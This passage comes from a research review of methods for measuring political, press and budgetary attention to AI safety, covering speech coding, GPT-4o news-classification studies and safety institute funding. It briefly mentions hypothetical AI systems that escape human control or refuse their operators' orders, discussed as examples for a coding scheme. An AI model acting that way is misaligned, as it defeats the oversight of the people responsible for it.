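Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer also studied the European Parliament. According to *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from CAIS, a German institute for internet research, the parliament's narratives about AI hardly changed between 2020 and 2024, even after ChatGPT. They centred on the belief that coordinated regulation can govern AI effectively. This is compatible with Suter's finding, because members can talk about AI far more often and still tell the same story about it. A rise in AI speeches is therefore no evidence that their content has shifted towards new dangers.

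*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six US Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. To trace the industry's influence, the researcher grouped the testimony into themes and wrote memos about the assumptions behind it. This is a good way to find out how witnesses connect safety to other subjects, and it could help someone write a codebook, but it doesn't measure what share of the testimony is about safety.

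The closest attempt to measure concern about existential risk is *What Washington Says About AGI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. It used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search for public statements on AI by every member of Congress. GPT-4o then scored each member on how seriously they took artificial general intelligence (AGI), how much they worried about AI as a risk to humanity, and how much they focused on competition with China. The project cost about $300.

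Most of the members with the highest scores for existential risk were Democrats, but taking AGI seriously had no obvious link to ideology. The essay lists 21 members who take AGI seriously and describes seven as concerned only or mostly with losing a race to China. A count of speeches that mention AGI would therefore include many that have little to do with safety.

However, these scores are a poor guide to attention. Each score covers a politician rather than a speech, so someone who mentioned extinction once could score as high as someone who mentions it every week. Claude found no substantial quotes for 151 members, which may mean that they rarely discuss AI or that their remarks are hard to find online. The writer checked some scores and found them reasonable but noisy, and did not report an agreement statistic.

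### Real remarks that would test a safety code

Debate titles seem to be an easy way to find AI safety speeches. One team assigned a topic to each agenda title in the Danish parliament by hand, then gave every speech under that title the same topic. The method should work for at least one British debate. Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025) records a debate in Westminster Hall, the House of Commons' second debating chamber, on the motion that the House "has considered AI safety".

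Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025) includes a speech that describes AI as a once-in-a-generation opportunity, recounts the history of the British safety institute, and raises the danger of chatbots that promote suicide to children. If coders classify every speech by the title of its debate, they will count the praise for AI as attention to safety. They will also miss any warning about AI that a member gave in a debate on defence or schools.

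Tagging sites offer finer labels. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) files a House of Lords question under two general policy areas, public administration and science, and adds narrower tags such as "ai safety controls", "ai development oversight" and "superintelligent ai regulation". Tags like these help people find a debate, but they overlap too much to count as separate issues, because nearly any speech that fits one of the three fits the others.

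Committee meetings and informal sessions mix subjects even more. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from Rep. Min's office, describes a 2026 discussion in which members of Congress raised fake pornography, the military's use of AI, energy consumption and sensitive data. When the unit is the remark, a coder has to classify each one separately. The table shows classifications for some of those remarks, and for others from Congress and the Westminster Hall debate, using ParlaCAP's topic descriptions and the working definitions.

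| Remark | Likely CAP topic | Working definition |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots may promote suicide and self-harm to children | Health, technology, or law and crime | AI safety |
| Criminals could use AI to create new pandemics (Senator Mike Rounds) | Health or defence | AI safety |
| A more intelligent species may replace humans, as humans did Neanderthals (Representative Brad Sherman) | Technology | AI safety |
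| An AI system might stop American forces from using lethal force on moral grounds (Representative John McGuire) | Defence | Probably AI safety |
| Should it be illegal for AI to put someone's likeness into pornography? (Representative William Timmons) | Civil rights, or law and crime | AI ethics |
| Falling behind China in AI would be worse than any other risk (Representative Nancy Mace) | International affairs, defence or technology | General technology policy |

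McGuire's remark is the hardest to code. A weapon that refuses its operator's orders acts against human intentions, so the remark fits the definition of AI safety. But some people would consider a system that declines to kill safer than one that always obeys. The codebook needs a rule for this, and the simplest is to code the failure of control that the speaker describes, whether or not the coder thinks the refusal would be good.

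Some speeches need more than one code. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* to show AI escaping human control, and then warned that China was pushing to dominate AGI. A coder limited to one label would have to choose between loss of control and rivalry with China, although Krishnamoorthi's argument depends on both.

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" in AI has expanded to cover both milder harms and new kinds of harm. This is another reason not to code speeches by each speaker's use of the word. An analyst could keep the definition constant by recording the type of harm and its severity in separate fields.

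Much of the work for such a study has already been done. Chueri and Törnberg plan to release their data and code on publication, and another team could apply a safety codebook to the 19,411 candidate speeches, including the ones about work. That team would need its own human-coded sample with plenty of hard cases, as Chueri and Törnberg had. Estimating how many relevant speeches the word lists missed would be harder. If only one in 10,000 of the other speeches concerned AI safety, the count would omit about 150, and a random check of 500 speeches would most likely find none of them.

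## Coding AI risks in the press

Parliaments keep a full record of their speeches, but no equivalent exists for news, so researchers have to choose which outlets to cover. Paywalls then block much of what those outlets publish. A single article also often describes several AI risks.

### Adapting a policy codebook to the front page

Boydstun avoided most of the sampling problem by coding only the front page of the *New York Times*, which usually carries 5 to 12 stories. Boydstun also extended the CAP list with topics that newspapers cover but legislatures seldom discuss, such as sports, fires, churches and deaths.

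Each story gets one topic code. Coders read only the headline and the first three paragraphs. If a story fits several topics, they ask how an ordinary reader would classify it. By this test, a story about a serial arsonist is about crime rather than fires. With a few exceptions, all stories in the same storyline, such as a lobbying scandal, must get the same code. If a storyline turns out after a few weeks to be about something else, the coder changes the earlier codes. Boydstun wanted to record the topic and leave framing, the angle from which a story presents its topic, for separate study.

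These rules would spread stories about AI risk across different codes, much as CAP's rules do with AI bills. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) gives examples of *Wall Street Journal* headlines that are plainly about AI risk. One is about hackers with AI being harder to stop. Boydstun's coders would probably file that story under crime, because the codebook classifies stories about internet security by the activity involved. Another is about a "Godfather of AI" who still fears human extinction, for which the nearest code is probably general technology. A story about the European Union's AI Act would go under international affairs, like any foreign story in which the United States isn't a major actor.

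The storyline rule is useful for measuring attention to an event. Suppose a teenager dies after long conversations with a chatbot, and a newspaper covers the death, then a lawsuit, then a Senate hearing. The rule keeps these stories together, but it hides any change in how the newspaper defines the problem. The codebook has a precedent for giving a technological danger its own code, since all stories about the Y2K computer bug go under 170999.

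### The harms in 42,853 articles

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) tried to cover as many outlets as possible. They searched GDELT, a database of online news, for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that contained any of 41 terms. Most of the terms were about AI, but the list also included "virtual reality" and "weapons system".

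| Stage | Articles left |
|---|---|
| Search results | 1,218,058 |
| National news outlets only | 235,636 |
| Outlets with a usable rating of political bias | 163,314 |
| Text successfully downloaded | 42,853 |
| Some effect of AI, good or bad | 32,439 |
| At least one negative effect | 16,312 |

Paywalls, sign-up pages and missing pages blocked about three-quarters of the articles the team tried to download. This sample therefore can't show whether subscription newspapers cover AI differently from free ones. Shen had the full text of 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles, so paywalls weren't a problem, but all the articles came from one newspaper with a business readership.

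The final sample came from 27 countries, though 43% of the downloaded articles were American. GPT-4o classified articles by whether they described an effect of AI, then summarised each negative effect in one sentence. This produced 47,731 summaries of harms, about three per article.

Two of the researchers independently assigned each of 1,060 of these summaries to a single category. They started with 16 categories from an existing list based on government and company policies, and added 16 more as they read. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.97, far above the 0.59 to 0.68 for the people who coded Croatian speeches for ParlaCAP. It probably helped that a one-sentence summary usually has one subject, and that the coders kept revising the definitions as they worked through the same sample. A new coder with only the finished definitions might agree with them much less.

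GPT-4o then labelled the same summaries, and the team grouped the categories into 12 broader ones before scoring the model's labels. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Category | Harms found by people | Harms flagged by GPT-4o | Correct flags | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks | 38 | 48 | 36 | 0.84 |
| Ethical risks | 28 | 34 | 16 | 0.52 |
| AI governance risks | 65 | 76 | 35 | 0.50 |

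With so few cases, these scores are imprecise. GPT-4o found 36 of the 38 existential risks, so its true recall could plausibly be from about 82% to 99%. For ethical risks, the range is about 37% to 76%. The gap between those two categories is therefore very likely real, though its size is uncertain. The difference between ethics and governance could easily be due to chance.

### Why extinction is easier to code than ethics

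Existential risk is narrowly defined here as the possible extinction of humanity or collapse of civilisation because of AI. Sentences about other topics rarely mention human extinction. Only environmental risks, a similarly narrow category, scored higher, and GPT-4o's perfect F1 there came from 18 cases.

Ethical risks cover unequal access to AI as well as fairness, accountability and transparency. A sentence about a hiring tool that treats women unfairly could fall under ethical risks or discrimination. AI governance risks are harms that result from policies and regulations, so a complaint that weak rules let the police misuse facial recognition could fall under governance, privacy or authoritarian use. Allaham and colleagues read the model's mistakes and found that most of the labels were plausible alternatives. Only 155 of the 1,060 harms (14.6%) had a clearly wrong label.

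The broad category of societal risks still scored 0.75. But it combines six finer categories, including political misuse and deception, and the team calculated the scores after combining them, so GPT-4o lost no credit for confusing one of the six with another. The score for existential risks did not benefit from this kind of merging.

The prompt in the study's appendix defines "existential_threats" as unequal access to AI, fairness and transparency, which is nearly the same as its definition of ethical impacts. This is a misprint, or possibly a real mistake, as the correct definition appears elsewhere in the appendix. If GPT-4o received the prompt as printed, it found 95% of the existential risks from the label alone, which suggests that a category's name matters a lot. In that case, the duplicate definition may also have lowered the score for ethics.

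The score of 0.84 is also a poor guide to how well a model would code AI safety as a whole. For example, this scheme puts injuries from malfunctioning AI under "system and operational risks", a category with an F1 score of 0.51.

GPT-4o was worst at recognising when a summary contained no harm. The human coders put 97 of the 1,060 summaries (9.2%) in that class, and the model recognised only about 5 of them. In the full set, it labelled fewer than 400 of the 47,731 summaries as "no impact" or "other". If the sample is representative, the model wrongly put roughly 4,000 summaries that describe no harm in the risk categories.

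### How much coverage each risk gets

The team analysed only the six categories in which the model found at least 70% of the cases.

| Risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as overreliance and loss of creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as hate speech and child abuse material | 8.3% |
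| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Privacy appeared in 13.6% of the articles and discrimination in 13.0%, each nearly twice the share for existential risk. This supports the team's view that the press pays more attention to present harms than to existential risk. But the table leaves out system and operational risks, the third-largest category at 14.2% of all harms. Much of what counts as AI safety under the working definition is missing from the ranking because the model coded it badly.

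The percentages also depend on the denominator. Existential risks appear in 7.2% of the articles that describe a harm but 2.8% of all the downloaded articles, and they make up 3.5% of the harms. None of these is a share of all news, so the study can't show whether the press as a whole paid more attention to existential risk after ChatGPT.

The results also depend on the rules for coding stories that cover several issues. For example, an article about a school buying AI tutors might mention parents' worries about their children's data and end with a professor saying that AI might wipe out humanity. Boydstun's coders would file the article under education without reading as far as the professor's comment. Allaham and colleagues would count it once under privacy and once under existential risk, where it would carry the same weight as an article entirely about extinction.

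European outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.0% of articles, compared with 6.7% for North American outlets. However, 87% of the European articles in the download came from Britain and Ireland. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) finds that North American news emphasises caution more strongly than innovation or collaboration. The two findings are compatible, because a cautious article may well be about jobs or privacy rather than existential risk.

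Worldwide, right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles and left-wing outlets in 6.8%. The most dramatic figures are for right-wing outlets in Australia and New Zealand, which mentioned existential risk in 23.1% of articles and societal risks in 61.5%. Those percentages would be consistent with 3 and 8 articles out of a sample of only 13, and according to the study, such outlets have only a marginal presence in the region.

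### Nearly the same news under the MIT taxonomy

In July 2025 the same team published a second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. It covers the same period with nearly the same search terms, but only six countries. This time the team used the seven domains of the MIT taxonomy and identified 36,793 harms in 12,385 articles.

GPT-4o did far better, with an average F1 of 0.90 on 300 hand-labelled harms. Scores ranged from 0.76 for human-computer interaction to 1.00 for "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", and most were above 0.85. Seven broad domains are easier to tell apart than about thirty narrow categories. The perfect score should be read with caution because the study doesn't report how many of the 300 harms were about system safety. If there were 30, the true recall could still be about 90%. The study also gives no figure for agreement between human coders.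 The prompt printed in the appendix lists the categories from the January study instead of MIT's, so other researchers can't use it to repeat the classification.

System safety appeared in about 19% of the articles, compared with 7% for existential risk in the January study. Most of that gap probably comes from differing definitions, since MIT's system safety domain also includes unreliable and opaque systems.

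| Country | Articles | Share from the largest outlet | System safety | Discrimination and toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,983 | 10% (*Forbes*) | 20.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 2,114 | 38% (*The Guardian*) | 18.9% | 21.2% |
| India | 1,255 | 47% (*Times of India*) | 14.8% | 15.5% |
| Australia | 561 | 40% (*Sydney Morning Herald*) | 14.4% | 20.5% |
| Israel | 266 | 71% (*Jerusalem Post*) | 21.4% | 25.9% |
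| South Africa | 206 | 72% (*Daily Maverick*) | 18.4% | 24.3% |

The differences between countries in system safety are statistically significant overall, and the lower shares in India and Australia are too large to be chance. Israel's lead over the United States could easily be chance, since it rests on 57 articles. The bigger problem is that the Israeli and South African figures mostly describe one newspaper each. A significance test assumes that the articles are independent draws from a country's press, and they are not. Some outlets are also listed under the wrong country. The American list includes *The Economist*, which is British, and Channel NewsAsia, which is Singaporean.

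Malicious use was a more common subject than system safety in all six countries, ranging from 31.1% of articles in the United States to 38.7% in Australia. But the malicious use domain combines cyberattacks and weapons with scams and propaganda, and the study doesn't report results by subdomain.

### One code, two meanings

Allaham and colleagues also compared American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Coverage of system safety differed significantly between the groups, and so did its content. Left-wing outlets mostly wrote about systems that work badly, such as a chatbot whose guardrails users can easily break, while right-wing outlets concentrated on dangerous capabilities, extinction and loss of control. This fits the January finding that the right mentions existential risk more often. Two newspapers could therefore have the same share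 of "AI safety" articles but cover quite different risks.

The code for discrimination and toxicity has the same problem. It applied to 36.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 24.9% from left-wing ones, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the right cares more about AI ethics. Many of the right-wing examples concern bias against conservatives, or Google's Gemini portraying America's founding fathers as people of colour. The left-wing examples include mortgage software that discriminates against applicants of colour and the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error. The code correctly records all of these as complaints about bias, but researchers would need another field to record whose treatment each outlet is concerned about.

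The sample of outlets also matters. About a quarter of the right-wing articles came from NewsBusters, a site devoted to exposing liberal bias in the media. That purpose may partly explain the high figure for discrimination. The sample includes 130 articles from Hot Air, a conservative blog, and 366 from the *New York Times*, though their readerships differ by a much larger ratio.

### Newer studies with human checks

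For *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a much larger collection from English and Chinese news. They found 777,100 reports about AI risk among 683 million records. For 2,285 incidents, two experts separately reviewed a language model's draft labels, and a third person settled disagreements. The experts' agreement (kappa) was 0.74, though seeing the same draft labels may have raised it.

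When Zhang and colleagues tested models on these labels, the best average F1 was 0.61 for MIT's domains and 0.37 for its subdomains, both far below the July study's 0.90. The task was harder, because each incident came with five news summaries and could have several labels, and the best models were fairly small ones that the team had trained further. Even so, the low subdomain score is a concern, because researchers need subdomains to separate an AI system with misaligned goals from one that is merely unreliable. Human coders also struggled with the taxonomy in *Unmitigated?* (2026), which applies it to company reports. Their agreement had a kappa of only 0.43 to 0.72.

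RiskNet also separates reports of specific events from general discussion of risk. In a random sample of 2,000 reports on AI, 193 described an event and 407 discussed risk more generally. The incident database includes only the events. That makes sense for tracking harm, but it leaves out most warnings about loss of control, which are usually opinion or analysis. The database also combines all reports of one event into a single incident, and some incidents have more than 100 reports. A study of attention should count each report, because repeated coverage is part of what it measures.

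Shen's study, unlike the others, measures coverage as a share of all articles. The share of *Wall Street Journal* articles containing both an AI term and a risk term rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. The risk terms include common words such as "fear" and "crisis", which can appear anywhere in the article, so many of the matches are coincidental. Shen sorted the articles into 18 topics with software that groups words that tend to occur together, then read the 20 most typical articles in each. In four of the topics, three or fewer of the 20 were about AI risk.

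Shen then matched the remaining topics to MIT's domains by comparing their most common words with the domains' definitions. Discrimination and system safety both got a weight of zero. A domain could get zero even if the newspaper covered it, as Shen's own example of the headline about human extinction shows. The series labelled "misinformation" rose most sharply when the newspaper covered the EU AI Act, American executive orders and technology companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen wanted to test whether investors react to such news, and they may well do so. But as a measure of attention, the series counts some AI safety news as news about misinformation. Shen hand-coded 360 articles but checked only whether they were about AI risk, so the hand-coding couldn't reveal the mislabelling.

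### Time horizon as a stand-in for safety and ethics

Some researchers sort risks by when they might happen, assuming that safety is about the future and ethics about the present. An early example, *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), covers opinion pieces in Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. The researchers searched for "AI" and "artificial intelligence", read the 318 pieces they found, and kept the 74 that were really about AI. A keyword count alone would have been more than four times as high.

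Three academics, from economics, computer science and political science, divided up the 74 pieces. They gave each piece a subject label and recorded whether its core argument concerned a short-term risk (a concrete, present problem), a long-term risk (a hypothetical scenario, a threat to humanity's existence, or both) or no risk. They coded 31 pieces as short-term, 11 as long-term and 32 as no risk. Only one person coded each piece, so the study has no measure of agreement between coders. The team had also tried a language model, Gemma, but found its risk codes unreliable.

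Politicians wrote 14 of the pieces, none of them about long-term risk. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 pieces on long-term risk, and with numbers this small, a single keen writer can create an apparent trend.

A piece's time horizon doesn't reliably indicate whether the coders labelled it "Risk". They gave nine pieces that label, and six of those were long-term. The other five long-term pieces had different labels. They labelled sixteen pieces "Ethics", and some of those didn't discuss risk at all but argued, for example, that a machine could never have a moral compass.

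Under the working definitions, the two divisions cut across each other:

| | Present or near-term | Distant or hypothetical |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | A chatbot encourages a user to harm himself | An AI system escapes human control |
| AI ethics | Police use facial recognition that misidentifies Black people | A future government uses AI to end privacy for good |
| Neither | Automation makes it harder to find a first job | AI makes most work unnecessary |

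A long-term code would probably pick out AI safety fairly precisely, because most writers who worry about the distant future of AI worry about catastrophe. But it would miss all the safety problems that already exist, which are common. In RiskNet's incidents, the two most frequent subdomains were unreliable systems (19.8%) and cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (18.2%), well ahead of privacy (5.9%). The exact shares are doubtful because the model that assigned the labels scored poorly on subdomains. Even so, a short-term code would group nearly all of these incidents with ethics.

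The line between long-term and present risks also moves. A columnist who warned in 2016 that criminals would use AI to break into computers described a hypothetical risk. By the time the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hackers with AI were harder to stop, the risk was a present one. A count of long-term risks would fall as predictions came true, even if newspapers covered AI safety as much as before or more.

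Coding schemes can also mix up the timing of a risk with attitudes towards it. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes an earlier scheme that sorts AI news into four narratives: existential risk, immediate societal risks, balanced risks and effective accelerationism, which favours faster development. An article arguing that fears of extinction are overblown is about existential risk, but a coder might well file it under accelerationism.

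Researchers can avoid these problems by recording the kind of harm and its timing in separate fields. RiskNet does something similar, with one field for the type of risk and another for whether the harm has happened or is only possible.

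## Tracing AI safety money in budgets

Talking about AI safety takes little commitment from legislators and newspapers, so researchers also look at what governments pay for. Budgets are harder to code than speeches, even though they have official categories and exact amounts. The categories show which agency gets the money and its broad purpose, but a single line may pay for a supercomputer, a training scheme and a team that tests models.

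### How governments classify money

The US government sorts its spending by agency and by budget function, such as national defence or energy. The Congressional Research Service's *Downloadable Federal Budget Data* explains that one function often includes spending by several agencies. An agency's spending can also be split among several functions. *Agency and budget function crosswalk, federal R&D funding, by budget function*, a table from the federal centre for science statistics (NCSES), lists the Energy Department's research under three.

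Government Executive (2026) reports that the president's budget request for fiscal year (FY) 2027 includes $1.2 billion for AI at the Energy Department, some of it for seven AI supercomputers. A table of spending by function would not show this money as AI. CAP's usual rules wouldn't classify it as AI spending either, because the Policy Agendas Project's *General Coding Guidelines and Major Topics and Subtopics* tells coders to file discussions of the Energy Department's appropriations under energy.

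A budget figure can also refer to any of four stages. The president requests money. Congress appropriates it, which gives agencies budget authority, or permission to commit funds. An agency then obligates the money by signing a contract or awarding a grant, and the Treasury pays it out in an outlay. Requests are evidence of the president's priorities and appropriations of Congress's, and the amounts can differ widely. For FY2026, according to Federal Budget IQ, Congress gave the research account of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) $492 million more than the president requested. Much of the difference was for local projects that members of Congress had chosen.

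### The CAP budget series and COFOG

CAP has an American budget dataset that starts in FY1947, described by Jones and Koski (2017) in *Budget Authority Data Codebook*. The team used the functions and subfunctions of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, instead of reading budget lines and assigning them CAP topics. It then adjusted the amounts for inflation and made the categories consistent over time. For example, OMB moved fish and wildlife spending to a different subfunction, and the team moves it back every year. This work is necessary because the historical series are incompatible and officials did not tabulate them consistently, as Jones, Baumgartner and Lovett (2012) explain in *Constructing a Reliable and Consistent Budgetary Series for the US National Government*.

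*Budget Authority-Policy Crosswalk* (Jones and Koski, 2025) compares OMB's codes with CAP's topics, which helps connect spending with hearings and laws. A researcher could use the comparison to ask whether Congress spends more on energy in years when it holds more hearings about energy. Researchers can't use it to isolate AI, because neither list has a code for AI. In the *Complete List of Topics and Subtopics Used by OMB*, the function for science and technology has only two subfunctions, one for general science and basic research and one for space. OMB files NIST's money under commerce instead.

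The international equivalent is the Classification of the Functions of Government (COFOG), which the United Nations publishes and national statistical offices use to report spending comparably. It has ten divisions, including defence, economic affairs, health and education, and each division has a group for research. A health ministry's study of AI diagnosis would therefore count as health research, and an army's test of an autonomous drone as defence research. A national AI safety institute could go under research on economic affairs or research on public order and safety, so two countries with identical institutes might well code them differently. Statistical offices also often give one code to a whole agency or programme because they can't classify every payment.

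COFOG has no class for AI. Statisticians may eventually fill part of this gap, because the 2025 System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for measuring economies, makes estimates of AI investment a priority. According to *Measuring AI investment*, from the OECD's AI observatory, the techniques for making these estimates are still under consideration. The estimates would cover investment in AI as a whole, without separating out safety.

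### Searching the text of grants and contracts

Individual grants and contracts contain much more detail than budget tables. For the OECD paper *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects*, Yamashita, Murakami and colleagues (2021) searched research grants in 13 funding streams from eight countries and the European Commission.

The search terms came from two existing lists of AI terms, plus words that software found in similar contexts in AI journals and grant databases. The most ambiguous terms were removed, and the rest were divided into core and non-core. A project counts as AI-related if its abstract has one core term, such as "machine learning", or two non-core terms. "Neural network" is non-core because it can also mean a network of brain cells. Agencies with confidential databases can run the search themselves and share only the totals.

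The OECD's summary, *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D*, reports that funding rose seventeen-fold, from $207 million in 2001 to almost $3.6 billion in 2019. Some of that growth comes from funding streams that have no data for the early years. Among streams with data for every year from 2008 to 2018, funding rose about fourfold, from $525 million to $2.2 billion.

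The search includes projects that use AI as well as those that develop it, so a grant for finding tumours with machine learning counts in full. The team sorted the projects into 21 topics under five themes, none of which is safety. Adding safety terms to the search would probably produce as many false matches as it does with speeches, so people or a model would have to read the AI projects' abstracts to pick out those on safety.

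The AI Index applies a similar idea to spending on AI more broadly. Stanford HAI puts American public investment in AI between 2013 and 2024 at about $20.4 billion, of which $15.9 billion was grants, $3.9 billion was contracts and the rest was a more flexible kind of agreement. The American figures are obligations, and the team counts an award's money only from the point when AI first appears in it. European contracts come to $3.7 billion over the same period, but contract notices there often give only a ceiling, the most a government might pay, and comparable grant data don't exist. Europe therefore looks roughly level with the United States on contracts, but far behind if American grants are included. Stanford HAI sensibly presents contracts and grants separately.

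Counting contract ceilings can also change what the money appears to be for. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* finds that the Defense Department accounts for 98.9% of the potential value of federal AI contracts, or $90.7 billion. In Stanford HAI's figures for 2024, the department accounts for 74% of obligations under contracts and similar agreements but about 2% of AI grants, which brings its share of all AI obligations to about 12%. The years differ, but most of the gap between 99% and 12% arises because the first figure counts contract ceilings and the second counts obligations, including grants.

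### Official AI labels

Some governments ask agencies to label their own AI spending. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) divides American computing research into twelve categories, including AI. Agencies also estimate how much of their spending in the other categories supports AI, such as the AI part of a robotics programme.

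| AI research, $ million | FY2024, actual | FY2025, estimated | FY2026, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI category | 2,237.0 | 2,357.4 | 1,834.0 |
| AI share of other categories | 1,674.3 | 1,833.9 | 988.8 |
| Total | 3,911.3 | 4,191.3 | 2,822.8 |

The apparent one-third fall in the total in FY2026 compares the president's request with an estimate based on what Congress enacted. The council notes that final amounts for computing research tend to exceed requests. The label "actual" is also slightly misleading, because it means final budget authority rather than money paid out.

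The second row is less informative than it looks. More than half of its FY2026 amount comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIH reports the same AI shares in all three years, 40.3% of its spending on large-scale data and 24.3% of its spending on computing infrastructure. It seems to apply fixed percentages instead of reviewing its projects each year. If so, a cut to NIH's computing budget would lower the AI figure even if its scientists were doing more AI work.

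Stanford HAI's total for 2024 is about $5.9 billion, roughly 50% more than the official figure of $3.9 billion. The two totals cover different spending, since Stanford HAI's includes purchases of AI tools and the official one includes research that agencies do themselves.

The council gives no separate amount for safety. The closest part of the AI category is a focus area called "security and resilience of AI systems", which covers making AI systems easier to interpret and control. It also covers defence against AI-driven cyberattacks. If agencies reported spending by focus area, researchers would have a rough upper limit on funding for some kinds of AI safety research, but they would still need to separate that research from the cyberattack defence.

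### The budgets of dedicated bodies

Adding up the budgets of government bodies set up to work on AI safety avoids much of this classification. The clearest case is the UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its research plans, DSIT (2025) allocates the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. DSIT describes this as enough to maintain current operations, but with any inflation, a flat £60 million will buy less each year.

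The institute's American counterpart is NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). For FY2026, Congress directed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives CAISI's current funding as $11.0 million, so NIST may have added money from elsewhere. It reports that the president has requested $28.0 million for CAISI for FY2027, in a budget that would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Congress was still working on the FY2027 bill in June 2026.

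Staff numbers are the clearest public measure of the EU AI Office's work on safety. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. The European Commission lists other units for robotics, regulation and innovation, so counting everyone in the office would more than triple the number of safety staff. Counting only the safety unit may leave out some relevant legal work in the regulation unit.

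| Body | Period | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 2025/26 | £66 million | Allocated by its department |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million a year | Planned |
| CAISI | FY2026 | up to $10 million | Appropriated |
| CAISI | FY2027 | $28.0 million | Requested |
| EU AI Office, safety unit | Latest count | over 40 people | Employed |

None of these amounts is actual spending. DSIT warns that its plans are a guide and may not match final spending, because it intends to move money between programmes and years. The difference could be large. The National Audit Office (2025) reports that DSIT as a whole spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024–25, about eleven times the institute's annual budget.

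Staff numbers are also hard to compare. DSIT (2026) reports that the British institute has over 100 technical staff, but multiplying the EU's 40 by the British cost per person would ignore differences in salaries and computing costs. The size of a budget also doesn't show whether it is enough for the job. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that compares the office's resources with its legal duties. The report finds the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose AI models by 2030.

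Analysts who add grant data to these budgets also have to avoid counting money twice. According to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, the British institute runs a £5 million fund that gives researchers up to £200,000 per project. If that money comes out of the institute's budget, adding the grants to the budget would count it twice.

### One programme, three totals

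Suppose country A has an AI programme worth 100 million that spends 10% of its money on safety testing. Country B has no such programme but gives 30 million to an AI safety institute. An analyst could attribute A's money to AI safety in three ways:

| Attribution rule | Country A | Country B | Bigger spender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the whole programme if any of it is for safety | 100 | 30 | A |
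| Count only the share for safety | 10 | 30 | B |
| Count the programme only if safety is its main purpose | 0 | 30 | B |

A ranks well ahead of B under the first rule but behind B under the other two. The rules can also produce different trends. If A doubles its programme but keeps spending 10 million on testing, its total doubles under the first rule and doesn't change under the others.

Counting only the share for safety is the most accurate rule when the share is known. Often someone has to estimate it, and NIH's unchanging percentages suggest how such estimates can become outdated. Counting programmes by main purpose requires less information, but it undercounts safety spending by governments that build testing into larger programmes. If A's finance ministry made testing a separate budget line, A's total under that rule would rise from 0 to 10 million without any new spending.

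Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, for example, reports that the £240 million for Britain's AI Security Institute is part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, most of which is meant to expand the country's use and production of AI. If the plan is the unit, Britain's spending on AI safety is £2 billion, £240 million or nothing, depending on which of the three rules is used. All three rules give £240 million if the institute is the unit and all its work counts as AI safety.

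The choice can also reverse the order of Britain and the United States. Britain is ahead if one counts only dedicated institutes, since its £60 million a year is several times CAISI's current budget and more than twice the budget requested for it. If one counts whole programmes, the United States is far ahead, because its government requested $2.8 billion for AI research in FY2026 alone, some of it for making AI controllable, while Britain's £2 billion is spread over several years.

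### Dual-purpose and classified work

Even dedicated institutes do work that serves several purposes, so an analyst who counts their whole budgets is treating all of that work as AI safety. According to Gates and Szakal's slides, CAISI's extra $17 million would pay for testing AI systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats, which fits the working definition of AI safety, but also for analysing Chinese models, speeding up innovation and promoting American AI abroad. In Britain, the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that the AI Security Institute works with the national security community to help AI deliver economic growth.

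Defence testing is even harder to classify. Testing whether a targeting system mistakes ambulances for tanks is about safety, because the failure could kill people, but testing whether the same system works in fog may be mainly about winning battles. One contract could easily pay for both, and defence contracts are so large that small assumptions about the safety share matter. If only 1% of the $90.7 billion in potential contract value were for safety testing, that would be $907 million, more than 80 times CAISI's current budget.

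The best solution is to report a range. The narrow total would include only work whose main purpose is AI safety. The broad total would add robustness, security and defence testing, with an estimate of the safety share of each where possible. The range will be wide. For the United States in FY2026, counting only CAISI gives about $11 million, while counting all the AI research funding that agencies requested gives $2.8 billion.

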